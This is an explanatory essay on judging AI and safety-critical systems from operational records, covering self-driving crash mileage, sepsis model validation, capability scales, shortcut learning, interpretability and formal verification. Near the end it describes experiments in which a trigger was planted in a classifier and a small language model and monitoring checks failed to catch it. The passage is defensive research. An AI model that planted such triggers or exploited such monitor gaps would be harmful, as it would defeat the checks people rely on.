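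Suppose customers are asking how much the insurer will pay, and nobody knows whether an answer was right until the claim is settled. After three months, staff have settled 95% of the routine claims and 40% of the unusual ones, and the assistant was right on 97.6% of the settled claims. That figure is inflated because it leaves out the hardest cases, which staff keep for themselves, and many of the next hardest, which take longest to settle.

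If the insurer assumes nothing about the 7,200 open claims, it can conclude only that the assistant was right on between 90.2% and 97.8% of the requests it received. It could narrow this range by having senior staff work out the correct amount for a random sample of the open claims. For rare requests there is nothing to audit, so the insurer would have to let the assistant draft answers to some of them while staff continue to send their own.

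Acting on a system's output can also hide the outcome. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a safety monitor that can overrule a self-driving car's planned movement. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and the answer depends on how they model the other drivers.

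Logs may also omit what kind of failure occurred. In Salako and Muhammad's example, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, brakes needlessly twice and misses a hazard twice. If the log records only the total of four failures, a reader can't tell how many were missed hazards. Salako and Muhammad show that even analysts who try to use such data cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

People can have complete records and still disagree about what counts as a failure. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool used in US criminal justice to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool discriminated against Black defendants, because its rate of false alarms differed by race. The developer replied that the tool met a different standard of fairness, which requires a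 given score to mean the same risk in every group. Both sides used the same data. The insurer should therefore define what counts as a wrong answer before it examines its records.

### How many miles would be enough

The most detailed debate about service records concerns self-driving cars, because crashes are easy to count and human drivers provide a standard for comparison. In the 2016 RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers.

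They used the exact calculation behind the rule of three. If R is the probability that a car completes one mile without a failure, a clean run of n miles gives confidence

C = 1 − Rⁿ, so that n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

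Other goals require different distances:

| Goal, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than the human rate, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Detect a rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

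The first row is a minimum, and many good cars would fail the test it describes. A car as safe as human drivers would have a 95% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles. The chance would be 78% for a car twice as safe, and about 25% for one ten times as safe.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't drive enough test miles before release to establish safety, as measured by deaths and injuries. They also noted that human drivers' safety record, the standard for comparison, is uncertain. The US death rate had fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 per 100 million miles, and by one estimate 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes go unreported. A large commercial service can cover the required distance much sooner than the 100-car test fleet they assumed, but by then the public is already exposed to the risk that the test was meant to measure.

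### Extremely low failure rates

Engineers met the same problem earlier with aircraft software. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Even this requirement leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

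In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of ten billion hours between failures. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years on average to see it fail, or 114 years for the first failure among 10,000 copies.

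Testers can fix each fault they find and extend the trend, but reaching the required level this way can still take too long. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment in which one program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed faults. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 fixes, but finding the last of these faults would take about 340,000 years. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find and its removal helps less.

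Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone should believe after a system has run for a time t₀ without failing. For an observer who starts with no view about the failure rate, they give the chance that it runs for a further time t as

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. An observer would need to have seen a billion failure-free hours to expect a billion more with the same probability. An observer who has only 1,000 hours of testing but wants to expect a million must base almost all of that confidence on something other than the testing.

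These arguments concern what testing can show, and a system may be far more reliable than anyone can demonstrate in advance. Bell's telephone switches in the US reportedly had no more than three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990, but people learned this from many copies in use. The arguments apply to failures so serious that even one in many millions of uses would be too many. The insurer can still measure an error rate of about 4% with a few hundred random cases.

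### Crash records and the claims people base on them

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that people often treat records that companies keep for regulators as if they were designed for comparing systems. Their main examples are two sets of US reports. California required companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements, occasions when the car stops driving itself and a person takes over. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, requires reports of certain crashes.

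A low number of disengagements may mean that a car drives well, that its routes are easy or that its safety driver is slow to step in. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), Zhao, Salako and colleagues also warn against basing safety claims on a falling trend in disengagements. The NHTSA reports cover actual crashes but not the miles each fleet drove. Several reports may describe the same crash, and some companies learn about their crashes more easily than others.

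An invented comparison of two fleets shows how missing mileage and different roads can mislead:

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Suburban driving | 80 crashes in 100 million miles | 4 crashes in 8 million miles |
| City-centre driving | 60 crashes in 20 million miles | 80 crashes in 32 million miles |
| Total crashes | 140 | 84 |
| Crashes per million miles | 1.17 | 2.10 |

Fleet B has fewer crashes than Fleet A, but its overall crash rate is almost twice as high because it does most of its driving in city centres, where both fleets crash more often. B has the lower rate on both kinds of road, 0.5 against 0.8 in the suburbs and 2.5 against 3.0 in city centres. A buyer with only the crash reports would prefer B, and adding the total mileage would change that preference to A. Comparing rates on the same kind of road would change it back to B, if the differences are larger than chance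 would produce.

Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", a statement of what has to be true before operational data can support a comparison. Evaluators would begin with the claim and then specify five things:

- the capability in question, and why the recorded event is a fair measure of it
- the exposure, such as miles or requests, over which they count events
- the conditions of use to which the claim applies
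- how events enter the record, and which ones may be missing
- who controls the data, who chose the comparison group, and how outsiders can check the result

Lin and colleagues present the contract as a concept and don't test it. It doesn't specify, for example, how closely two sets of roads must match. But an evaluator can use it to identify which questions remain after a crash count, and can also apply it to a better study.

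Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has published comparisons that include mileage. Lin and colleagues cite one that covered 7.14 million miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by Waymo's own researchers, covers driving without a human at the wheel up to January 2025. It compares Waymo's crashes, taken from the NHTSA reports, with human crash rates for the same locations and the same types of road and vehicle.

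The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Compared with the human benchmark, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer of these collisions with a reported injury (95% interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer in which an airbag inflated (76% to 98%). The intervals allow for chance in the number of crashes but not for errors in the human benchmark. Those errors would have to be very large to change the conclusion. If the benchmark were twice the true human rate, the reduction in collisions with a reported injury would still be 92%.

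The study meets several terms of the contract by stating the outcome, exposure and conditions, but it meets the last term less well because Waymo supplied the mileage and its researchers built the comparison. Lin and colleagues call this a tension between access and independence, since the company has the best data but also an interest in the result. They would keep operators involved but require open methods and, where possible, independent replication.

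Even a record with no deaths would also be weak evidence that Waymo has a lower death rate than human drivers, who at the US average rate would have about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles. The record covers only the places where Waymo was driving. By early 2026, Waymo had opened to the public in ten US cities, according to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026). For a new city, the earlier record is evidence only to the extent that the roads, weather and drivers are similar to those in the places it covers.

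### One hospital after another

Hospitals face this problem whenever they buy a system developed elsewhere. A well-known case is a model from Epic, a US supplier of electronic health records, that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's medical centre.

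The researchers measured the area under the curve for Epic's sepsis model, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but the model scored 0.63 at Michigan. At the alert level the researchers examined, it raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. These figures describe a past version of the model at one hospital, so they don't show how a current sepsis model performs. The case does show that hundreds of hospitals can adopt a system before anyone outside the company publishes a thorough check.

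Testing at more hospitals helps, but the average result is not what the next hospital needs. Suppose researchers test a model at ten hospitals, with so many patients at each that chance within a hospital hardly matters. It detects 60% of sepsis cases on average, and the standard deviation between hospitals is 10 percentage points. The 95% interval for the average is

60 ± 2.26 × 10 / √10, or about 53% to 67%

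where 2.26 replaces the usual 1.96 because there are only ten hospitals. But an interval for the result at one new hospital has to include the differences between hospitals:

60 ± 2.26 × 10 × √(1 + 1/10), or about 36% to 84%

With 100 hospitals, the interval for the average would shrink to between 58% and 62%, but the interval for a new hospital would still run from about 40% to 80%, because adding hospitals doesn't make them more alike. A new hospital that needs a model to detect at least half of its cases could therefore buy this one because of its average and find that it detects too few.

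The second interval is valid only if the new hospital is like a random draw from the same population as the ten. A small rural hospital may have little in common with ten university hospitals. Such a hospital would do better to run the model on its own patients for some months without showing staff the alerts, then compare the alerts with the diagnoses.

Even this would leave out how people use the result. *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) analyses a 2025 study of language models as medical assistants. A model diagnosed 95% of cases correctly from doctors' written descriptions. When people described the symptoms to the model themselves, only 34% of them could identify the condition afterwards, no better than people without a model.

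Raman and colleagues attribute 12 points of the 61-point gap to the way people worded their questions, 19 to the back-and-forth conversation and 30 to what people did with the model's answers. They say researchers can reduce the first two by building more realistic benchmarks, but have to observe people to measure the third. They therefore recommend evaluating in stages, ending with behavioural studies or randomised trials.

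### Releasing a system in stages

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that only large-scale use can remove the uncertainty about a self-driving car's safety, but that this uncertainty is too great to justify large-scale use. It proposes that developers decide whether to deploy on the basis of testing, sound engineering, feedback after release and a good safety culture, and accept that some uncertainty will remain.

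Staged release limits harm while evidence builds up. Medicine has long worked this way. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers must test a drug in stages before giving it to vulnerable patients, and that doctors and manufacturers report side effects after approval. These reports helped reveal that COVID-19 vaccines could cause heart inflammation, which led to a warning and a changed dose for males aged 12 to 17. They can uncover a failure nobody was looking for, but estimating its rate also requires knowing how many people were exposed.

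Each stage's value as evidence depends on how the operator chooses its users. If the insurer gives its new assistant to a random 1% of customers, the results are a fair guide to what would happen if it gave the assistant to 10% during the same period. If it starts with its own staff, or with customers who volunteer, the next stage will bring in people who differ from the first users. Even with random selection, fraudsters may not look for a weakness until the assistant handles every claim. And if the insurer moves to the next stage after two weeks but claims take three months to settle, it will expand before it has seen the assistant's mistakes.

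The process would be slow for a developer with no other evidence. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, one million miles without a death would give a 95% chance that the next 53,000 miles would also be free of deaths. If every stage had to meet that standard, the developer could increase the total by only about 5% each time and would need about 110 stages to reach 275 million miles. The chance of completing all of them without a death would be one in 275.

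### Combining a prior claim with failure-free operation

Developers usually have evidence besides the service record, such as simulations and checks on the software. Bayesian inference can combine the two. The assessor begins with a prior, which states how probable each failure rate is before any driving, and updates it as the miles accumulate. But few assessors can justify a complete prior, and when failures are rare, the result depends heavily on the details they invent to complete it.

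Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the assessor. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states a probability θ that the failure rate is at or below a target ε, and the lowest failure rate any car could achieve. Many priors fit these statements. The method finds the one that gives the least support to the claim that the failure rate is at most p, where p is higher than ε.

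If there are no failures in n miles, the worst prior puts all the good cars exactly at the target and all the bad ones just above the limit. The odds that the claim is true are then at least

θ / (1 − θ) × ((1 − ε) / (1 − p))ⁿ

Suppose the limit is the human death rate and the target is a hundred times lower. The table gives the miles without a death that would bring the assessor to 95% confidence:

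| Prior confidence that the car meets the target | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

An assessor who starts with 90% confidence needs only a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's distance. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that high prior confidence could reduce the required testing to a feasible level. But most of the final confidence then comes from the prior, so the assessor has to defend it. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how many similar systems, checked in similar ways, turned out to be free of safety faults. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who begins with no view and sees n successes in a row. They put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which reaches 90% after eight successes. They add that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar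 two pieces of software are. A developer of self-driving cars is also unlikely to have eight comparable successes.

The result is also sensitive to a single failure. Zhao and colleagues give one failure per million billion miles as an example of the lowest possible rate. With that minimum and a 90% prior, one death would raise the required distance from 69 million to about 1.6 billion miles. The assessor said only that good cars meet the target, so after a death, the worst prior consistent with that claim assumes good cars almost never fail. The death is then strong evidence that this car isn't a good one. An assessor could avoid such an extreme result by justifying a more detailed prior.

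The calculation assumes that the chance of failure is the same on every mile and that the miles are independent. But developers update their cars and move them to new places. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a constant failure rate may still be a reasonable approximation if a simple safety system, such as one that stops the car, prevents most serious failures whatever the rest of the software does.

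Salako and Muhammad describe a way of combining this method with staged release that its developers call "confidence bootstrapping". The operator calculates a conservative minimum for the chance that the car will complete the next limited period without a failure, rather than asking whether it will always be safe enough. The early periods are short because there is little evidence, and each period without a failure supports a longer one. The forecast still applies only if the next period resembles the earlier ones.

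When a developer changes the car or the place, the assessor has to make a claim about how the old and new failure rates are related. Zhao and colleagues extend their method to this case, for example when an assessor has reason to believe that the new roads are less demanding. Waymo planned to open in 2026 in London, where traffic drives on the left. Its miles in Phoenix could support a forecast for London if the company had good evidence of how much riskier London's streets are for its cars. That evidence would have to come from tests in London or from knowledge of how the cars drive.

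## Evidence about how the system produces its successes

Two driverless cars could have equally good records in Phoenix for different reasons. One might use the markings and signs to determine which side of the road to drive on, while the other always keeps right, which is always correct in Phoenix. In London, the first car might still drive on the correct side, but the second would drive into oncoming traffic.

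Knowing why a system succeeds can help researchers predict how it will behave in conditions that no test has covered. They can measure abilities that the system uses across many tasks, examine its internal workings to see how it produces answers, or prove mathematically what it will do. Each method still requires an assumption about the new cases, but that assumption may be easier to defend than the assumption that future use will resemble the test.

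### Predicting success from demands and abilities

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, predicts whether a person will answer a question correctly from the person's ability and the question's difficulty. A common version is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where P is the chance of success, θ is the ability, b is the difficulty on the same scale, and a sets how quickly the chance falls as questions get harder. If ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. With an ability of 4.3 and a equal to 1, the chance of success is about 79% on a question of difficulty 3 and 33% on one of difficulty 5.

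Analysts usually estimate a question's difficulty from the results of everyone who has answered it, so they can't say much about a question that nobody has tried. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by rating each question's demands from its text, on 18 scales they wrote that run from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long it would take a competent person. Length matters because each step adds a chance of error. A model that gets each addition right 95% of the time will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time, even if all ten are equally hard. A separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

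The researchers used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks on these scales. On a sample of the questions, its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people. The researchers then ran 15 language models on the questions. For each model and scale, they fitted a curve like the one above, using only questions on which no other demand had a higher rating. They defined the model's ability as the level at which it had a 50% chance of success. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 on knowledge of the natural sciences.

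An ability measured this way depends less on the mix of test questions than an average does. Llama got 62% of the roughly 3,800 science questions right. If somebody added 500 copies of every level 5 question, its average would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level and its ability would stay the same.

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model to predict individual results from the ratings. They compared these predictors with a language model they trained to predict success from the text of the question, and with a simpler predictor based on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. The table gives the area under the curve, the measure used in the sepsis study, for telling questions a model gets right from those it gets wrong. The figures are averages weighted towards the more accurate models.

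| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Trained language model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

Predictions based on the ratings were no better than the trained language model's on familiar tasks, but they worsened less as the questions became less familiar. On new benchmarks, predictions based on the embeddings were slightly worse than guessing. Those based on the ratings also got worse there, especially for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study, the figure fell from 0.85 to 0.71.

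Microsoft's web page *ADeLe* reports that forecasts for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B were about 88% accurate on new tasks. This may be a loose description of the area under the curve, which is not the percentage of forecasts that were correct. The area was 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Llama on new questions from familiar tasks, and 0.85 and 0.84 on new tasks.

*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) applies a related idea to agents. It aims to predict a task's difficulty from its description, using the results of 497 combinations of models and supporting software on 5,230 tasks. The data average only 1.2 attempts per combination and task, so they provide little evidence of whether an agent that succeeds once would succeed again.

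This approach could help the insurer because a new type of case can make demands similar to those of cases already tested. The insurer's test may contain no request about a fire in a house halfway through its sale. The insurer could still rate how much legal knowledge, logical reasoning and so on such a request requires, then predict the assistant's chance of success from its results on other questions with similar ratings. It wouldn't need to know the correct answer to the request. To forecast average accuracy, it would still need to know how often requests with each combination of demands will occur.

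The test questions would have to include similar levels and combinations of demands. Zhou and colleagues suspect that such gaps explain much of the decline on new benchmarks. Their collection had few very hard questions, and only about 300 that contributed to the curves for understanding other people's beliefs and intentions. An insurer relying on it would have little basis for predicting how the assistant handles a long message from a distressed customer who assumes that staff already know about the fire.

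The ratings must also capture everything that affects success, and *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that they do. Language models' performance in that study varied widely depending on which fact they were predicting, even within one dataset. Success in predicting one fact was therefore weak evidence of success in predicting another on the same subject. Detailed demand ratings might explain some of this variation, but the insurer should check its predictions on at least a few real requests of each new kind.

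### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model that scores well on tests may depend on something that will be absent from later cases. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (Vandenburgh, 2023) discusses a model that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays. Its developers took the images of infected patients from one collection and those of other patients from another. The two collections differed in the amount of space above the patient's shoulders, and the model learned to use that difference. It did very well on test images from the same collections but less well on images from elsewhere.

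This is shortcut learning, which Robert Geirhos and colleagues described as a general problem in 2020. In the same year, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues described underspecification, in which the training data and the usual test are not enough to determine which of several solutions a model has learned. They trained models that differed only in their random starting points. The models scored similarly on held-out data but gave different results when conditions changed. A developer who picks one of these models by its test score is therefore choosing its behaviour under new conditions more or less at random.

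Inspecting a model might reveal which solution it has learned. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) tested this with models that classify sequences of brackets. One possible rule is to accept a sequence if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A stricter rule also requires the brackets to nest properly. Both rules accept `(())` and reject `(()`, and the training data contained only sequences on which the rules agree. They disagree on `)(`, which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but in the wrong order.

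Models that scored perfectly on the ordinary data tended to follow one rule or the other on new sequences. The researchers could usually predict which rule from the model's internal activity on ordinary data alone. They looked at attention heads, the parts of a model that control how much each position in a sequence draws on the others. Models whose heads tracked the nesting usually applied the stricter rule on new sequences. This pattern was still predictive in some models that didn't use those heads to apply the rule. In those models the tracking accompanied the rule without causing it, so it might fail to predict the rule in models trained another way.

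Finding information inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it. *The Objective Decides* (2026) examined twelve models with a probe, a small program that estimates a particular quantity from a model's internal activity. The probe perfectly recovered the quantity needed for the task from all twelve. Yet six of the models relied on a shortcut and averaged 14% accuracy on new data, while the other six got everything right. A second measure, of how much each model used the quantity, separated the two groups.

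Across the twelve models, this measure correlated at 0.97 with accuracy on new data. But the models fell into two very different groups, and any measure that clearly separated the groups would have correlated highly, so the result doesn't show that this measure could detect smaller differences. The researchers also knew what shortcut the task contained, whereas the insurer would first have to work out what its assistant might be relying on.

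*Legible Failures* (2026) found a similar gap between the information present in a model and the information it uses, in language models that had to keep track of who had which obligation. When a model answered wrongly, a probe recovered the right answer from the model's internal activity between 47% and 80% of the time across eight models, compared with 25% for guessing. Disagreement between the probe and the model's answer was a good sign of an error. The insurer could use such disagreements to decide which replies staff should check, but it would need to test whether the warning still works on unfamiliar requests.

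Two studies suggest that internal evidence is most useful when conditions change. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, predicted whether language models would answer correctly on tasks such as retrieving facts and following instructions. On unfamiliar data, predictions based on internal features that caused the model's answers did better than predictions based on other features. *Tri-Info* (2026) predicts when a robot will fail. In familiar conditions, its prediction score was about the same with or without access to the controlling model's internal activity. When conditions changed, the score was 0.865 with access and 0.794 with only the robot's actions and body position.

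The robot study also shows that internal signals can be misleading. When the researchers used eight signals instead of three, the score barely changed in familiar conditions but fell from 0.87 to 0.74 in new ones. The extra signals reflected patterns specific to the familiar conditions, so the monitor had the same fault it was supposed to detect in the model.

These studies show that examining a model's internals can reveal a future failure that its test score does not. They don't yet give an insurer a general procedure, because they used narrow tasks where researchers could easily define success. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting failures to generalise as a significant challenge for current methods.

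### What formal verification proves

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set. Suppose a very small neural network receives two numbers about a claim, x and y, and marks the claim as urgent if its score is above zero. It calculates

h₁ = max(0, x − y)

h₂ = max(0, y − 0.2)

score = 2h₁ − h₂

An engineer wants to know whether the network marks every claim for which x is between 0.4 and 0.6 and y is between 0.1 and 0.3. Over that range, x − y is between 0.1 and 0.5, and so is h₁. The value of h₂ is between 0 and 0.1. The score is therefore at least 2 × 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the network marks every such claim. The proof covers infinitely many inputs, and it holds however often each occurs.

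Verification software can calculate ranges through a larger network in the same way, one layer at a time. The ranges tend to become too wide, because the calculation may combine extreme values that can't occur together. The software can then fail to prove a property that the network has. More exact methods take much longer on large networks.

Even a successful proof covers only the stated inputs and the stated property. The calculation above doesn't apply to a claim with y at 0.5, and it doesn't show that the claims in the range are urgent. Somebody has to specify which inputs matter and what the system should do with them.

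The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 illustrates the difficulty. About 37 seconds after launch, the rocket went off course and destroyed itself. Its navigation software, which engineers had reused from Ariane 4, had tried to store a value for horizontal velocity in a format that can't hold numbers above 32,767. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* says formal verification would have detected the error. But that depends on which velocities the specification covered. A proof that the value always fits could have been correct for Ariane 4's velocities but not for Ariane 5's, so engineers who reused the proof along with the software would have missed the error.

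The insurer can't write down a complete definition of a correct reply to a customer, but it can verify some of the ordinary software around its assistant. The program that sends payments could refuse every payment without a record of a successful policy check, and engineers could prove that it does so whatever the assistant writes. No customer message would then lead to an unchecked payment, provided that the check itself works and no other program can send money. The proof wouldn't require a sample of future messages. It also wouldn't show that the assistant is competent, since it would hold even if the assistant gave everyone nonsensical answers.

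### Detecting when a system has left its range

A company that can't establish that a system will work everywhere may still be able to detect when the system has moved outside the conditions it can handle. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, define a system's "competence envelope" as the range of conditions in which its predictions are reliable and its explanations are faithful and stable. An explanation here measures how strongly each input feature, such as a word, affects the output.

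Shakhovska and colleagues justify the second requirement with a theorem. Two spam filters could be identical except that one lets through any email containing a certain code word. If the word never occurs in the test data, the filters score the same on accuracy, confidence and every other measure calculated from their outputs on those data. Once spammers learn the word, only one of the filters still works. Shakhovska and colleagues prove that no such measure can distinguish two systems of this kind, and conclude that detecting the difference requires information about how the system reaches its decisions.

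The theorem covers only evidence from the test distribution, and it shows that more test cases from the same source can't help. It doesn't rule out adversarial search, because a tester who tried emails with the code word would find the fault without looking inside the filter. If a company rents a model it can't inspect, Shakhovska and colleagues recommend that the supplier or an outside auditor with access carry out the check.

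They also built a monitor that works without the correct answers. It combines how different the new inputs are from the old ones, how far the explanation has shifted, and how uncertain the system is. They tried it on classifiers that predict which messages will be popular. One was trained on Telegram messages about war from January 2026, and its error rate rose from 13% to 35% over the following months. Another was trained on Reddit posts about climate from 2019, and its error rate rose from 15% to 35% by 2023. The rank correlation between the monitor's readings and the real error rates was 0.60 on Telegram and 0.90 on Reddit.

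A correlation of 0.90 over five years, from 2019 to 2023, means that the monitor put one pair of neighbouring ranks in the wrong order. That is a good result, but almost anything that rises steadily will correlate strongly with a rising error rate. A stricter test would include periods in which the inputs changed a lot but the error rate didn't.

The paper also reports that the monitor can cut errors by 28% when the system declines to answer the riskiest inputs. That figure matches the Reddit result, in which the system refused half of the posts and the error rate on the rest fell from 32% to 23%. When it refused 30%, the error rate fell only to 27%. An insurer with similar results would have to pay staff to handle half of its requests to get the 28% reduction.

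In another experiment, a simulated attacker planted a rare cue in the training messages, so that the classifier learned to treat any message with the cue as popular. The attack eventually worked on 88% of the attacker's messages. Accuracy on test data that also contained the cue rose from 73% to 89%, so a developer watching accuracy would have thought the classifier was improving. Only the explanation measure tracked the attack, shifting from 0.10 to 0.18, but the paper sets the limit at 0.20, so a check using that limit would still have passed the classifier.

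Shakhovska and colleagues planted a trigger phrase in a small language model, but their explanation check missed it because they had calculated the explanations on messages without the phrase. They say this experiment doesn't establish a general method for language models. Their framework's formal guarantees apply only if new cases are like the old ones or differ from them in limited ways. If the difference has no known limit, they say the system should decline to answer.

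### Whether a good record is enough

Philosophers disagree about how much evidence of how a system produces its successes matters to trust. Durán defends computational reliabilism, the view that people are justified in believing an algorithm's output if a reliable process produced it, even if they don't understand the algorithm's inner workings. The process includes the people and practices around the algorithm, so evidence of reliability can come from technical tests, the scientific knowledge that went into the design, and scrutiny by other researchers and the public.

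A computational reliabilist therefore also needs more than a high success rate. Durán discusses a neural network that supposedly identified criminals from photographs of their faces with about 95% accuracy. Its developers had no theory connecting faces to crime, and the accuracy came almost entirely from similarities between the training and test photographs. In Durán's view, the developers had relied on the wrong kind of evidence.

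Durán takes seriously the philosopher Paul Humphreys's objection that a sufficiently serious error can give us grounds to stop regarding a system as reliable, even if it hardly changes the system's success rate. For example, a facial recognition system with an excellent record might place an innocent person at a crime scene.

Part of this objection is about cost, which an insurer can handle by giving expensive mistakes more weight. But an error can also be evidence about how a system works. Suppose an investigator is 95% sure that the facial recognition system compares faces. If it does, it will confuse two people who look nothing alike once in a million comparisons. If it relies on the background of the photographs instead, it will do so once in a thousand. After a single mistake of this kind, the odds that the system compares faces fall from 19 to 1 in favour to about 53 to 1 against. The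 success rate has barely changed, but the investigator now has good reason to doubt that the earlier successes are a guide to new photographs.

Durán replies that some serious errors are bad luck. He proposes running the algorithm again under similar conditions. If it makes the same error in independent runs, the fault is probably systematic and people should reconsider trusting it. This test is less informative for language models, which choose their words partly at random. If some feature of a request causes a false statement in 10% of replies, a second run won't contain the false statement nine times out of ten, even though the cause is systematic. The insurer would need dozens of runs before it could attribute the error to chance.

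One of Durán's proposals for systematic errors is to make trust conditional on the context. A face-recognition method may be reliable for uncovered faces, but that reliability extends to people in surgical masks only if the method also works for them. The proposal is sensible, but the user still has to find out whether the method works for people in masks.

Vandenburgh asks for more than reliability. In his view, users should trust a system's output only if they are in a position to know that it is correct, and knowledge requires that the output could not easily have been wrong. Someone who reads the time from a stopped clock may be right, but would have been wrong a minute later. Similarly, a model may identify a gull correctly because of the water in the background. If it would also have labeled a warbler as a gull in front of the same water, its correct answer was partly luck.

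This condition doesn't require every step inside the system to be relevant to the task. Vandenburgh describes a model that has to report whether x is 0 or 1, and also receives an irrelevant number y, which is either 0 or 1. It calculates x + 0.3xy and reports 1 if the result is above 0.5. An inspection would show that y affects the calculation. But the result is 0 when x is 0, and either 1 or 1.3 when x is 1, so the model is always right. Finding an irrelevant influence inside a system is therefore a reason to look for failures, but it doesn't prove that there are any.

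It is hard to decide which alternative situations are close enough to count. Moving a patient by a few centimetres is a small change in reality, but it alters most of the pixels in an X-ray. Vandenburgh suggests that closeness may depend partly on how probable a situation is where the system is used. If a Covid detector also reacts to SARS, its correct diagnoses are safe in a hospital where SARS is very rare, but not in one where it is common. He likewise requires resistance to deliberate attacks only where attacks are likely.

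Vandenburgh's condition resembles Freiesleben and Grote's definition of robustness, since both concern what a system would do under changes that may never happen. But if closeness depends on local probabilities, a hospital applying his condition needs to know something about its future patients. Both views of trust still require assumptions about deployment.

### Explanations also come from a sample

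Researchers learn how a system works by studying it on particular inputs, so their explanation might be true only for similar inputs. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) raises this problem for circuits, the groups of internal units that perform a task. According to the paper, methods for finding circuits implicitly assume a fixed data distribution, so it remains unclear whether a system uses the same circuit on different kinds of data.

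*Certified Circuits* (2026) tests whether circuits found on ordinary photographs still classify altered ones accurately, and whether a new search on the altered photographs finds the same circuits. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) reports that language models tend to carry arithmetic over from one format to another better when they use the same internal units for both. But the researchers say they have no theory of why this happens or when it should stop. Without one, the relation is another pattern observed in a sample, and it could fail for a new format.

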